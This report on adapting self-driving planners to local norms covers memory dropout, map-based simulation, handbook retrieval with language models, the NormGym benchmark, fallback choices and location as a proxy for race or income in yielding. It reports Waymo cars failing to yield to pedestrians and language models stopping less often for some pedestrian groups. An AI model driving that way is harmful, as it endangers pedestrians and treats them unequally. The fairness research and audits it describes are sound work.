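### Training with the local memory hidden

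The DLE planner may have no stored summary of past traffic at a place when the car arrives. Deng and colleagues prepare the planner for this with memory dropout. During training, the software blanks out the memory with a probability of one half each time it builds its graph of lanes and vehicles. When the memory is blank, the policy has to choose an action from the road layout and the vehicles it perceives.

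Without dropout, the policy would never have seen a blank memory in training, and it might respond as if the place were known to be quiet. With dropout, the policy learns what works best on average when it has no local information. In the earlier example, cars cut in 60% of the time at a factory gate and 5% of the time on the open road. If both places appear equally often in training and the policy can't distinguish them by their layout, it will learn to drive as if the chance were about 33% when the memory is blank. This gives the policy a general norm to fall back on, much like the 80% that every new town starts with.

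This fallback is limited by the mix of places in training. It also doesn't help when the memory is present but wrong, such as one from before the factory closed. Deng and colleagues never tested the finished planner with its memory switched off, or an otherwise identical planner trained without dropout, so it is unknown how well the technique works. Dropout alone only allows for using the full memory or none of it. In a place with a few records, engineers could use partial pooling on the memory itself by mixing the local histogram with a general one.

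### A new city known only from its map

Maps, speed limits and traffic counts exist for many cities where nobody has collected driving data. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) uses them to adapt a policy in simulation:

1. A network learns to drive by imitating people in one city, such as Boston.
2. Software builds a simulator from the new city's map and fills it with cars at a realistic density, each with a destination.
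3. Copies of the network drive all the cars. Each copy gets a reward of 1 for reaching its destination and −0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road.
4. A penalty on departures from the original policy keeps the driving humanlike.

In simulated Singapore traffic, the Boston policy reached its destination 42% of the time. After adaptation, it succeeded between 87% and 94% of the time, depending on which stage of training the engineer chose. A network that imitated drivers in 3,200 Singapore scenes succeeded 55% of the time. Adding those demonstrations to the new method improved its results only modestly.

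Most of this improvement came from learning the shape of Singapore's roads and which side to drive on, rather than from learning local norms. Before adaptation, 36% of the trips ended in failures that involved leaving the road, and afterward fewer than 1% did. Because each car interacts only with copies of itself, the copies can settle on any convention that works among them, whether or not people in Singapore follow it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a map doesn't capture local driving culture.

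Without a simulator of the new city, the gains are smaller. *RoCA* (2025) changes how a planner trains in the first city. For a planner trained in Boston and tested in Singapore without further adaptation, this lowered the error from 0.544 to 0.492 meters. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* adjusts a planner trained in Boston while it drives. In the three Singapore districts described earlier, this recovered between 10% and 36% of the accuracy lost in the move.

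### Adjusting a plan to the written rules

Traffic codes cover many places where no one has recorded a single demonstration. LLaDA, the system in which Li and colleagues use a language model to adapt a driving plan to the local driver handbook, needs no training on local data. It works in four steps:

1. It receives the current plan, such as "turn right", a description of the scene, and a note of anything unexpected, such as a honk from behind.
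2. The language model, GPT-4, picks one or two keywords.
3. Software finds the paragraphs of the handbook that contain them.
4. GPT-4 rewrites the plan to fit those paragraphs. In a driverless car, a planner then computes a new path.

LLaDA gave the correct local rule about turning right on red for both a San Franciscan driving in New York City and a New Yorker driving in San Francisco.

Li and colleagues showed eight such cases, along with the relevant law, to 24 people. In about 70% of the responses, participants said the instructions strictly followed the law, and in 83% they rated them very or extremely helpful. The participants didn't rate instructions written without the handbook, so the survey doesn't measure how much the handbook improves them.

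The driving test is less encouraging. Li and colleagues trained a planner on data from Singapore and tested it in Boston. LLaDA's guidance lowered the average error from 0.63 to 0.62 meters and the collision rate from 0.58% to 0.56%. These differences are tiny, although, as with AnyD, average error is a poor measure of compliance with local rules.

A further check of 50 examples each of a stop sign, a red light, heavy rain and a crossing pedestrian found no dangerous advice. With no errors in 50 examples, the true error rate in each situation could still be as high as about 6%. The rules for these four situations are also nearly the same everywhere, so the check provides little evidence about how well the model handles unusual local rules.

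LLaDA was too slow to control a moving car, and it depends on an accurate description of the scene. Its keyword search can also miss a rule that is worded differently in the handbook. *Knowledge Integration Strategies in Autonomous Vehicle Prediction and Planning* (2025) describes a later system that retrieves regional regulations and has a language model check each maneuver against them. That system also has delays, and its language model can make up rules.

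Finding the rules that apply without including many that don't is also difficult. Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, divided Chinese traffic law into 310 provisions and had a small language model match each one to a list of 227 road features and conditions. The table shows how many of the correct matches each method found and how many of its matches were correct.

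| Method | Correct matches found | Matches that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 96% | 19% |
| With retrieved definitions | 93% | 40% |
| Jian and colleagues' method | 95% | 76% |

The language model alone tended to match any provision that mentioned traffic lights to intersections and crosswalks, whether or not the law applied the provision to them. A car that relied on these matches would obey many rules that don't apply, such as slowing down for crosswalks that aren't there. Jian and colleagues instead trained a short sequence of numbers for each feature and fed it to the model along with the provision. They also built a monitor that checks whether a car complies with the law as it drives.

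Giving a model the relevant driving rule can greatly improve its accuracy. In Ma and colleagues' test of driving questions from six countries, one model answered 18% of the Japanese perception questions correctly without the relevant rule and 96% with it. The models often detected Japan's stop sign, an upside-down triangle, but didn't recognize it as a stop sign. Supplying the full handbook for all six countries was not consistently better than supplying only the relevant rule, since the model then had to find that rule in the handbook. Asking the models to reason at length before answering usually lowered their accuracy.

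### Norms that nobody has written down

A newcomer to a care home has to learn where to walk and who may change the television channel by watching what the residents do and what they object to. *NormGym* tests whether AI agents can learn such norms. A newcomer joins five to nine other agents in a simulated place, such as a café, where it has its own errands to do. One hidden norm applies to all of them, and the newcomer receives a penalty if it breaks the norm. Whenever any agent breaks it, a red X appears on that agent for everyone to see.

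The 50 norms are arbitrary so that a model can't rely on what it knows about real cafés. A norm may forbid a zone, require people to leave by a certain door, make the queue zigzag, or set the order in which people take seats. The newcomer has 200 steps to learn the norm and then must complete new errands without further learning. A trial counts as a joint success only if the newcomer finishes both parts of its errand without violations.

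| Agent | Joint success |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% |
| Best human result for each norm | 88.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol followed most norms once it knew them, so its main difficulty was learning them. The human score is based on the best performance on each of 25 norms, so an average participant would score lower. Claude Opus 5 did almost as well in layouts it hadn't seen, at 51.3%, so it learned more than a route through one room.

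The models learned mostly from penalties for their own actions, less from other agents' penalties, and almost nothing from watching agents comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred that agents had to keep at least a certain distance from members of other groups. It observed other agents break this supposed rule 173 times without a penalty, but dropped the rule only after being penalized for one of its own moves.

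Those 173 moves were strong evidence. In NormGym, every violation brings a penalty, so a single unpunished move refutes the rule. Even if people objected to only one violation in ten, 22 unpunished moves would be about a tenth as likely if the rule existed as if it didn't. Most people who took the test reported relying on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own mistakes.

This weakness matters more outside a simulation. A care robot that learns only from its own mistakes has to upset residents before it can learn their norms, and a self-driving car can't safely learn that way. Real people also object later or more quietly than simulated agents, or don't object at all. Training may help a little. After a small model was trained to choose permitted actions and judge other agents' actions, its score on new norms of the same type rose from 0% to 13.7%, but it still learned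 almost nothing from watching others.

### Choosing a fallback

A machine that still can't determine the norm for a context can follow the general norm, follow the most cautious norm it has, ask a person, or not operate. Safety floors, the limits that hold in every context, apply in all four cases.

Partial pooling and memory dropout supply the general norm when there are no local data. That norm is a good choice when places differ little and mistakes in either direction do about the same harm, but not for turning right on red. The turn is legal in most of the United States, so the general norm would allow it even where it is banned, and a ticket or a collision is far worse than waiting for a green light.

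At red lights in an unfamiliar city, a car does better to follow the most cautious norm it knows. Waiting at every one will annoy some drivers behind it but break no law. Many decisions, however, have no cautious option. No position on the road satisfies both the British norm of keeping left and the American norm of keeping right. Driving slowly can also be dangerous. If a car applied a 20 mph limit from a residential street on a freeway where traffic moves at 65, a driver 100 meters behind would have about five seconds to avoid hitting it. Indoors, a robot that stays quiet because some rooms require silence may fail to warn someone that it is coming around a corner with hot soup.

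Comparing expected losses, as in the earlier choice between a kitchen and a library, handles these cases better than always choosing the strictest norm. Suppose a car approaches an unfamiliar flashing sign that has a 10% chance of meaning "stop". In this illustration, driving on has a loss of 100 if the sign does mean "stop". An unnecessary stop has a loss of 1 on a quiet street, where it only causes a delay, but 30 on a fast road, where another car may hit the stopped car from behind. Stopping therefore has the lower expected loss on the quiet street but not on the fast road.

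| Action | Cost if the sign means "stop" | Cost if it doesn't (quiet street / fast road) | Expected cost on a quiet street | Expected cost on a fast road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 100 | 0 / 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Slow down gradually | 20 | 0.5 / 3 | 2.5 | 4.7 |
| Stop | 0 | 1 / 30 | 0.9 | 27 |

The car should stop on the quiet street and slow down gradually on the fast road, where stopping is the worst of the three options. The best choice also depends on the 10% chance, which may be little more than a guess in a place without data. If the chance were 60%, stopping would be best on the fast road too.

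Asking a person works well for a slow robot. Pepper, the robot that asked about the rules in ten rooms, needed about five seconds to confirm a room's label, but a car at 65 mph travels about 145 meters in that time. A remote operator may not know the local custom, and one bystander's answer is only one opinion. It is better for a company to put its questions to local drivers, residents and the police before its first car arrives, and store the answers.

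Not operating is the safest choice if the company decides on it before the trip, by leaving the area out of its service map. The people who live there then get no service, and the area will stay without data unless human drivers collect some. Once a car is on the road, however, it can't simply stop. Jian and colleagues list a Waymo taxi that made an illegal stop, blocked the road and hindered emergency crews, and a robotaxi from the Chinese company Baidu that stopped inside an intersection and caused long queues. A delivery robot that freezes in a hospital doorway could similarly block a stretcher. A machine that may need to stop operating should do so while it can still reach a parking space or an empty corner.

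A car can use several of these fallbacks in the same unfamiliar town. It might wait at every red light, keep pace with other traffic up to the posted limit, and refuse any route through a junction whose markings its software can't interpret. The company can choose the fallback for each decision in advance, when it has time to consider the harm a wrong guess would do in either direction.

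## When location stands in for race or income

A location input can do harm even where demonstrations are plentiful. The argument that it leads to unequal treatment by race or income has four steps:

1. A model that receives the neighborhood as an input learns how people behave in that neighborhood.
2. Neighborhoods differ in race and income.
3. Some of the behavior in the records is worse treatment of the people who live there.
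4. The model therefore reproduces the worse treatment as a local norm, and it falls mostly on people of one race or income.

One objection is that the records from a neighborhood may reveal little about its residents' norms, because many of the drivers live somewhere else. A study sampled 339 crashes in Milwaukee County from 2011 to 2015. About a quarter of those in which a car hit a Milwaukee pedestrian involved a driver from outside the city, according to TMJ4, a local television station. The drivers tended to be older and richer and were more likely to be white, as WUWM's *A UWM study reveals the demographics of who is often behind* (2023) reported. This suggests that a model would learn the "local norm" partly from visitors, though it doesn't show that visitors drive worse, since they may also make up a quarter of the traffic. Learning from visitors makes the problem worse, because a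 norm is something a community demands of its members, and visitors who drive past residents at a crosswalk are rarely doing what those residents demand.

Whether location can stand in for race or income depends on how finely the map is divided. A city label like AnyD's puts a city's rich and poor districts in the same context, so a model can't use the label to treat them differently. Mobileye's patent application describes a database with separate models for each road segment, which could allow different treatment of those districts.

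Engineers can also prevent the last step by programming the car to stop for everyone at a crosswalk, whatever local drivers do. But Pixel Envy's *Waymo Cars Usually Fail to Yield to Pedestrians at a Crosswalk* quotes Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler, who documented more than a dozen Waymo cars failing to yield at one crosswalk in a week. Many human drivers didn't stop there either. According to Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop For Pedestrians In Crosswalks?*, Waymo said that its car might decide not to stop if adjacent cars don't yield. A car with that policy will tend to yield less wherever local drivers yield less, even without a location input. The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) described the cars as getting impatient with pedestrians. These reports don't concern race, but they make it harder to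 assume that a driverless car will ignore how people around it drive.

The claim that drivers treat some residents worse needs the most evidence. Drivers may yield less in a neighborhood because its roads are wide and fast, not because of who lives there. An experiment can separate these explanations by having different pedestrians cross the same road.

### How drivers treat pedestrians of different races

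In *Racial Bias in Driver Yielding Behavior at Crosswalks* (Goddard, Kahn and Adkins, 2015), three Black men and three white men took turns crossing at a marked crosswalk without a traffic light in downtown Portland, Oregon. Observers counted the cars that passed each man and timed how long he waited for a driver to yield. Over 88 trials with 173 drivers, twice as many cars passed the Black men as the white men, and the Black men waited 32% longer.

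The National Institute for Transportation and Communities reports that in a second phase, drivers were also more likely to stop past the stop line for Black pedestrians, leaving those pedestrians less room to cross. This difference would not appear in data that covered only whether drivers yielded. At unmarked crosswalks, drivers rarely stopped for anyone.

The men wore identical clothing and followed the same routine, so the first experiment is good evidence that race affected drivers at that crossing. But it used only one crossing, so it can't show whether drivers behave differently in different neighborhoods.

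*Examining racial bias as a potential factor in pedestrian crashes* (Coughenour et al., 2017) compared two Las Vegas neighborhoods, one high-income and one low-income. One Black woman and one white woman each crossed about 30 times at a midblock crosswalk in each neighborhood. Drivers yielded to a woman waiting at the curb 51.5% of the time in the high-income neighborhood and 70.7% in the low-income one. A model that learned from these records would yield more often in the poorer neighborhood, the opposite of what the argument predicts.

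The effect of race also differed by site. At the high-income crosswalk, drivers yielded to the white woman waiting at the curb 47% of the time and to the Black woman 55% of the time. But once the women were in the road, cars drove through the crosswalk in front of the white woman in 2.9% of crossings and in front of the Black woman in 20.6%. These figures come from UNLV, the researchers' university. In the low-income area, neither measure differed significantly by race.

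The percentages for cars driving through match 1 crossing in 34 and 7 in 34, so the finding is based on about eight crossings. The comparison between neighborhoods is weaker still, because the speed limit was 45 mph at the high-income crosswalk and 35 mph at the other. The researchers wondered whether speed, road design or drivers' unfamiliarity with pedestrians explained the lower yielding.

The largest of these studies, *Disparities in Pedestrian Crossing and Driver Yielding Behaviors* by Haddad, Podnar and colleagues, analyzed video of 3,124 encounters between pedestrians and vehicles at two intersections in Austin, Texas. Drivers were less likely to yield when the pedestrian was Black or Brown, male, or older. The strongest predictor of not yielding was whether the pedestrian was crossing against the rules, which Black pedestrians also did more often. The statistical model included both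 race and crossing against the rules, so the second doesn't fully explain the difference by race. But the researchers didn't control how pedestrians crossed, so unrecorded differences, such as how confidently people stepped out, could explain part of it.

Haddad and colleagues also review an observational study of 20 Wisconsin intersections that bears more directly on location. Drivers yielded less to Black pedestrians, but yielding was not significantly associated with whether most pedestrians at an intersection were white. The study covered only 364 encounters, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference between intersections.

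There is therefore fairly good evidence that some American drivers treat individual pedestrians differently by race, but poor evidence that they yield less in Black or low-income neighborhoods as such. A model that takes location as an input can turn the first kind of difference into the second. Suppose drivers everywhere yield to 80% of white pedestrians and 60% of Black pedestrians. In a neighborhood where 90% of pedestrians are white and 10% are Black, drivers yield to 78% of pedestrians on average, and where those shares are reversed, they yield to 62%.

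A model that receives the neighborhood as input but can't detect race will learn those two averages. It will yield to 0.9 × 78 + 0.1 × 62 = 76.4% of all white pedestrians and to 63.6% of all Black pedestrians. The drivers' 20-point gap shrinks to about 13 points, but white residents of the mostly Black neighborhood now get the lower 62% rate too. A pooled model with equal data from both places would yield to 70% of both groups. In this example, the location input adds nothing useful about the places themselves, because drivers behave the same way in both.

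### Tests on models instead of drivers

All of these studies concern human drivers. No published experiment appears to have measured whether a model trained on driving records yields differently to pedestrians of different races, or whether adding the neighborhood as an input changes this. Beliveau, Haddad and colleagues warn in *Disparities in Pedestrian Crossing and Driver Yielding Behaviors*, a poster on the Austin study, that training on biased data could encode existing disparities, but they didn't test a model.

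The closest test concerns general-purpose language models, which some researchers use to make driving decisions. In *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started with written descriptions of 3,157 real street scenes in which a pedestrian was about to cross. They added one fact about the pedestrian, such as ethnicity, age or wealth, kept the rest of the description the same, and asked each model whether the car should stop.

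One small model, Qwen-3, stopped 92% of the time when the description didn't mention the pedestrian's gender, 61% of the time when the pedestrian was female, and only 10% of the time when the pedestrian was described as paralyzed. Three other models, including GPT-4o, stopped nearly every time for most groups, though some small differences were statistically significant. For example, GPT-4o stopped slightly more often for Jewish pedestrians than for Muslim, Christian or Sikh ones.

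Testing models on photographs is harder because no one has pictures of the same scene with different people in it. Yoldas and colleagues therefore asked models that read images to guess the pedestrian's traits and, separately, to decide whether to stop. They compared only scenes in which the model had already judged that the pedestrian wanted to cross and that the car needed to stop. Qwen-2.5-VL then chose to stop in 7% of scenes where it judged the pedestrian's skin "fair white" and in none where it judged the skin dark. SPHINX did the opposite, stopping for 20% of pedestrians it judged to be Black and 10% of those it judged to be white.

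These models drove poorly in any case, since they often failed to stop after outputting that a stop was necessary. Their estimates of skin tone may also depend on the light, so a night scene could affect both the estimate and the driving decision. The results show that a pedestrian's traits can affect a model's decisions without any instruction to consider them, and that the direction of the effect varies by model. Most of the models were small, all are now old, and none was given a neighborhood as input.

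### What makes an input a proxy

A proxy is an input that carries information about a protected trait and through which the trait affects the output. An input that only carries the information is correlated with the trait but isn't a proxy for it. For a location v and a trait T, such as race, the two conditions are:

1. Knowing v changes the probability of T, so P(T|v) differs from P(T).
2. The model's output depends on v, and at least part of that dependence exists because people with different values of T received different treatment in the training data.

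A thought experiment helps to check the second condition. Suppose the residents of two neighborhoods swap homes, while the roads, traffic and drivers' attitudes stay the same, and an engineer retrains the model on new records. If the output for each neighborhood changes because drivers respond to the new residents' race, the location was a proxy for race.

In the example with yielding rates of 78% and 62%, the two rates would switch places, so the neighborhood is a proxy. By contrast, suppose a city's richer residents live on a hill, and a car brakes earlier on steep streets. The car drives differently in rich areas, but it would brake just as early whoever lived there, so the slope is only correlated with income and isn't a proxy for it.

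Road design can be a harder case. Suppose a city once built wide, fast roads through Black neighborhoods because officials cared less about the people there. If residents swapped homes today, the roads would stay the same, so road width would pass the test. But race affected where the roads were built, and the roads affect how often drivers yield. Whether road width is a proxy for race therefore depends on how far back one traces the causes. A designer can see that the people on those streets are worse off without settling that question.

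### Two identical crossings

Two hypothetical crossings have the same width, markings, speed limit and traffic. Oak Street is in a mostly white, high-income neighborhood, and drivers yield to pedestrians 80% of the time. Mill Street is in a mostly Black, low-income neighborhood, and drivers yield 50% of the time. An engineer has equal amounts of data from both. The table shows how often a car that copies the learned rates would yield, and how many people it would drive past per 1,000 encounters on each street.

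| What the model learns from | Yields on Oak Street | Yields on Mill Street | Drives past (Oak / Mill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The neighborhood | 80% | 50% | 200 / 500 |
| Road design alone | 65% | 65% | 350 / 350 |
| Either one, with a floor of 80% | 80% | 80% | 200 / 200 |

If every car drove like the model conditioned on neighborhood, an average of one car would pass a pedestrian on Mill Street before another yielded, compared with 0.25 cars on Oak Street. The 30-percentage-point gap in yielding therefore means that four times as many cars would pass the pedestrian on Mill Street.

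A model that learns from road design alone treats both streets equally, but the car still drives past 700 people in total, because it yields less often on Oak Street and more often on Mill Street. The shared rate also depends on where the company collected its data. The car would yield 77% of the time on both streets if 90% of the records came from Oak Street, but only 53% of the time if 90% came from Mill Street.

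The floor does better on both counts. Like the safety floors on following distance, it holds in every context. The 80% figure is only an illustration. Where the law requires drivers to stop for anyone in a crosswalk, the floor should be 100%. A floor still allows differences above it. If drivers on Oak Street yielded 95% of the time, an 80% floor would leave a gap of 15 points.

A car's planner can make the gap larger than it was among drivers. Many planners choose the best action every time instead of matching how often people choose it. If such a planner takes whichever action is more common locally, it will always yield on Oak Street, and it would never yield on Mill Street if the yielding rate there were 49% instead of 50%.

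The floor should apply to the car's own actions but not to its predictions, because half the other drivers on Mill Street still won't stop. The car can make crossing in front of it safer by stopping well back from the crosswalk, so that the pedestrian and a driver in the next lane can see each other.

Collecting more data doesn't help, because the model's estimate for Mill Street is already correct. Partial pooling helps only where data are scarce. Mill Street has 400 records, so pooling them with a general rate of 65%, weighted as 20 observations, would raise its estimate only from 50% to 50.7%.

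### Deleting the location may not be enough

The simplest remedy is to remove the neighborhood from the inputs. But a driving model also receives camera images, which show houses, shop signs, parked cars and the condition of the pavement. Suppose these reveal which of the two neighborhoods the car is in 90% of the time, and nothing else in the images affects yielding. Among scenes that look like Oak Street, the drivers' average yielding rate is

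0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 50% = 77%

Among scenes that look like Mill Street, the rate is 53%. A model trained on the images learns these two rates. Since it mistakes one street for the other a tenth of the time, it yields 74.6% of the time on Oak Street and 55.4% on Mill Street. Deleting the label reduces the gap from 30 points to about 19, so almost two-thirds of it remains.

The 90% is an assumption, since visual cues are weaker within a country than between countries. A car that passes several blocks before reaching the crossing could do better, because it can combine many images. It could also infer the neighborhood from how nearby cars behave.

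Models can pass on personal traits in a similar way. When Yoldas and colleagues had a model describe 3,346 street scenes, it mentioned the pedestrian's gender 258 times without being asked, and they removed these mentions by hand. In a car where one model describes the scene and another decides what to do, the description would pass the trait to the second model.

Engineers can try to remove such information during training by penalizing the driving network whenever a second network can recover the neighborhood from the driving network's internal features. This can also remove useful information. If streets in one neighborhood have more parked vans, hiding the vans conceals the neighborhood but makes it harder for the car to anticipate a child stepping out between them. Limiting what the car may do on the basis of the neighborhood, as the floor does, is safer than relying on hiding the neighborhood.

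### Three audits and what they miss

An auditor can look for a proxy in three ways. The first is to train a classifier to predict race or income from the model's inputs. If the classifier can identify the neighborhood, census figures give the likely race and income of the people there. The second is to change the location label, keep the image and the road the same, and see whether the output changes. The third is to compare how the car treats different groups. The table shows what each audit would find in the Oak Street and Mill Street example.

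| Model | Inputs reveal the neighborhood | Change after swapping the label | Gap between the streets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighborhood label | 100% | 30 points | 30 points |
| Neighborhood label, floor of 80% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Camera images, no label | 90% | No label to swap | 19 points |
| Road design alone | 50% (chance) | No label to swap | 0 |

Testing whether a classifier can predict the trait from the model's inputs shows whether they contain information about the trait, but not whether the model uses it. The test therefore flags the model with a floor, even though that model treats both streets alike. If the classifier can't predict the trait, that is weak evidence that the inputs are harmless, because a better classifier might succeed.

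Swapping the label gives the clearest evidence of cause, since nothing else changes. Yoldas and colleagues' test with written descriptions does the same for personal traits. But the swap can't show what the model learns from images. It can also create combinations that don't exist, such as a Singapore label on a Boston street, and the model's output for these may mean little.

Comparing outcomes covers every way the trait can affect the car's behavior, including ways nobody has thought of, but it can't show the cause. An auditor who compared the two Las Vegas crosswalks would find a 19-point gap but couldn't tell how much of it came from the speed limits. The result also depends on which outcome the auditor measures. At the high-income crosswalk, an auditor measuring yielding at the curb would have found slightly better treatment of the Black pedestrian, while one measuring cars driving through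 the crosswalk would have found much worse treatment.

The audit also needs enough encounters. An auditor needs about 36 on each street to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between yielding rates of 80% and 50%, at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a difference between 80% and 70% takes about 290 on each street. In a large fleet, a gap that small could affect thousands of people a day, and a few afternoons of observation would probably miss it.

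The size of the areas can also change the results, just as different zone boundaries produced different learned norms. Larger areas average over the local differences that an audit is meant to find. *Mind the Gaps* (2025) audited a model that predicts which places people will visit next. When the audit grouped people by areas similar to ZIP codes, the model's accuracy was 39.0% for white users and 33.5% for Black users, a gap of 5.5 percentage points. When it grouped them by county, accuracy was 38.3% and 35.1%, a gap of 3.2 points.

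Treating neighborhoods equally doesn't guarantee that races are treated equally. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) compared methods that decide where to send police in Baltimore. A method based on long-term crime maps was the least fair by race in 75% of scenarios, measured by average police presence. Between neighborhoods, a method based on short-term maps was always the least fair, and the long-term method was usually the second least fair.

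People also cross streets far from home, so grouping pedestrians by home address is misleading. Someone who lives near Mill Street and works near Oak Street experiences both streets' yielding rates. *Assessing Predictive Models for Fairness Based on Activity-Space Patterns* (2026) proposes linking each person's outcome to the areas along their whole route, then looking for areas, or combinations of areas, with significantly different outcomes.

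An audit by race requires data on race, which a carmaker may not have or want. GPT-4o refused to guess the traits of pedestrians in photographs, so Yoldas and colleagues had to leave the model out of that test. The refusal protects people's privacy but makes unequal treatment harder to find. Staged crossings like those in Portland avoid the problem because the volunteers can state their own race.

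### When places really do need different driving

Ignoring location can harm the people it is meant to protect. In neighborhoods where the median household earns less than $15,000 a year, the pedestrian death rate is almost five times as high as in rich neighborhoods, according to figures that Haddad and colleagues cite. Researchers often attribute this to more walking and to a lack of crosswalks, signals and lighting. A car's sensors can detect some of these conditions, such as a missing streetlight, but not that night-shift workers cross in the dark to reach a bus.

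Suppose someone steps out unexpectedly on 1 trip in 1,000 on a dangerous street and on 1 trip in 5,000 elsewhere. Slowing down carries a penalty of 1, and failing to slow down when someone steps out carries a penalty of 2,000. The expected penalty for keeping speed is then 2 on dangerous streets and 0.4 on others, so a car that knows its location slows down only on dangerous streets. If a tenth of all trips are on dangerous streets and the car can't tell which ones, the expected penalty for keeping speed is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.56. This is less than 1, so the car never slows down, and people on dangerous streets are at greater risk than if it knew its location.

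The designer can largely avoid both errors by letting location add caution but never reduce it below the floor. This also fits the condition that a designer should be able to justify a context variable to the people it affects. Residents would probably accept a car slowing down because people often cross there in the dark, but they have no reason to accept it yielding less because other drivers yield less there.

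If a robotaxi drives more slowly in poor neighborhoods out of extra caution, trips there take longer, and the company might respond by serving those neighborhoods less. An auditor should therefore compare waiting times and refused trips by neighborhood, as well as yielding.

### European and American law

European law requires local data for some AI systems and separately limits the harm that local practices may do to ethnic groups. Article 10(4) of the EU AI Act requires the data behind a high-risk AI system to reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioral or functional setting where people will use it, as far as the system's purpose makes this necessary. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed this requirement to December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as certain systems for managing road traffic, and to August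 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The changes took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

Cars are mostly exempt because they fall under Section B of Annex I. Only a few articles of the Act apply to products in that section, and Article 10 isn't one of them. Future vehicle regulations can still impose the requirement on carmakers, since they have to take the Act's standards into account. The 2026 changes moved machinery, which includes many mobile robots, into the same section. The European Commission must add matching requirements to the machinery rules that apply by August 2, 2028.

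A model trained on data suited to a place doesn't have to copy everything people do there, so an engineer can still take the car's own yielding rule from the traffic code.

The changes also make some audits easier. A new Article 4a allows companies to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias, if other data isn't enough and they meet strict conditions on security and deletion. But the exemption for cars, read literally, applies to this article too, so a carmaker may not be able to rely on it for a high-risk driving system.

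The EU's main law against racial discrimination outside employment is the Racial Equality Directive of 2000. Under the directive, indirect discrimination can be established without proof of intent. It occurs when an apparently neutral practice puts people of one racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the practice has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it.

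The EU's Court of Justice ruled on a similar problem in *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria* (2015). An electricity company had installed meters about six meters above the ground in a mostly Roma district, where residents couldn't read them, and at normal height elsewhere. The court held that a shopkeeper in the district who wasn't Roma could also rely on the EU's Racial Equality Directive, because the practice affected everyone there. Similarly, if a robotaxi's settings for a neighborhood made it yield less to pedestrians, they would affect everyone who crosses the street there. But the directive doesn't cover income, and because it applies to goods and services, among other areas, its protection is less clear for pedestrians than for robotaxi passengers.

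US federal protection has become much narrower. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars discrimination by race, color or national origin in programs that receive federal money. Agencies' regulations under Title VI also prohibited disparate impact, which The National Law Review describes as a neutral policy that disproportionately affects a protected group, even without apparent intent. Since a 2001 Supreme Court decision, only the government has been able to enforce those regulations.

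The Justice Department removed its disparate-impact rules under Title VI in December 2025, and the Department of Transportation did the same on June 11, 2026 (Federal Register, *Rescinding Portions of Department of Transportation's Title VI Regulations*, 2026). Previously, the Department of Transportation could have acted against a federally funded transit agency if its driverless shuttles yielded less often in Black neighborhoods, even if nobody intended this. Now it would have to show intentional discrimination. The law firm Dorsey & Whitney (2025) notes that the Justice Department must also prove intent when it alleges discrimination through proxies. Title VI never applied to companies that receive no federal money, and it doesn't prohibit discrimination based on income.

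The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program lists similar steps by other federal agencies. In January 2026, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed to remove its disparate-impact rules and leave the question to the courts. The Fair Housing Act's own standard remains unless Congress or the courts change it, and state and local fair housing laws may still impose liability, according to AJJCS's *DOJ Final Rule Eliminating Disparate Impact Liability* (2025). But these laws concern housing and would be difficult to apply to a car that fails to stop.

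American pedestrians may therefore get more protection from ordinary traffic law. Where state law requires drivers to stop for people in a crosswalk, a driver who doesn't stop for someone in one on Mill Street breaks the law, regardless of who the person is, the driver's reason, or how often other drivers stop.
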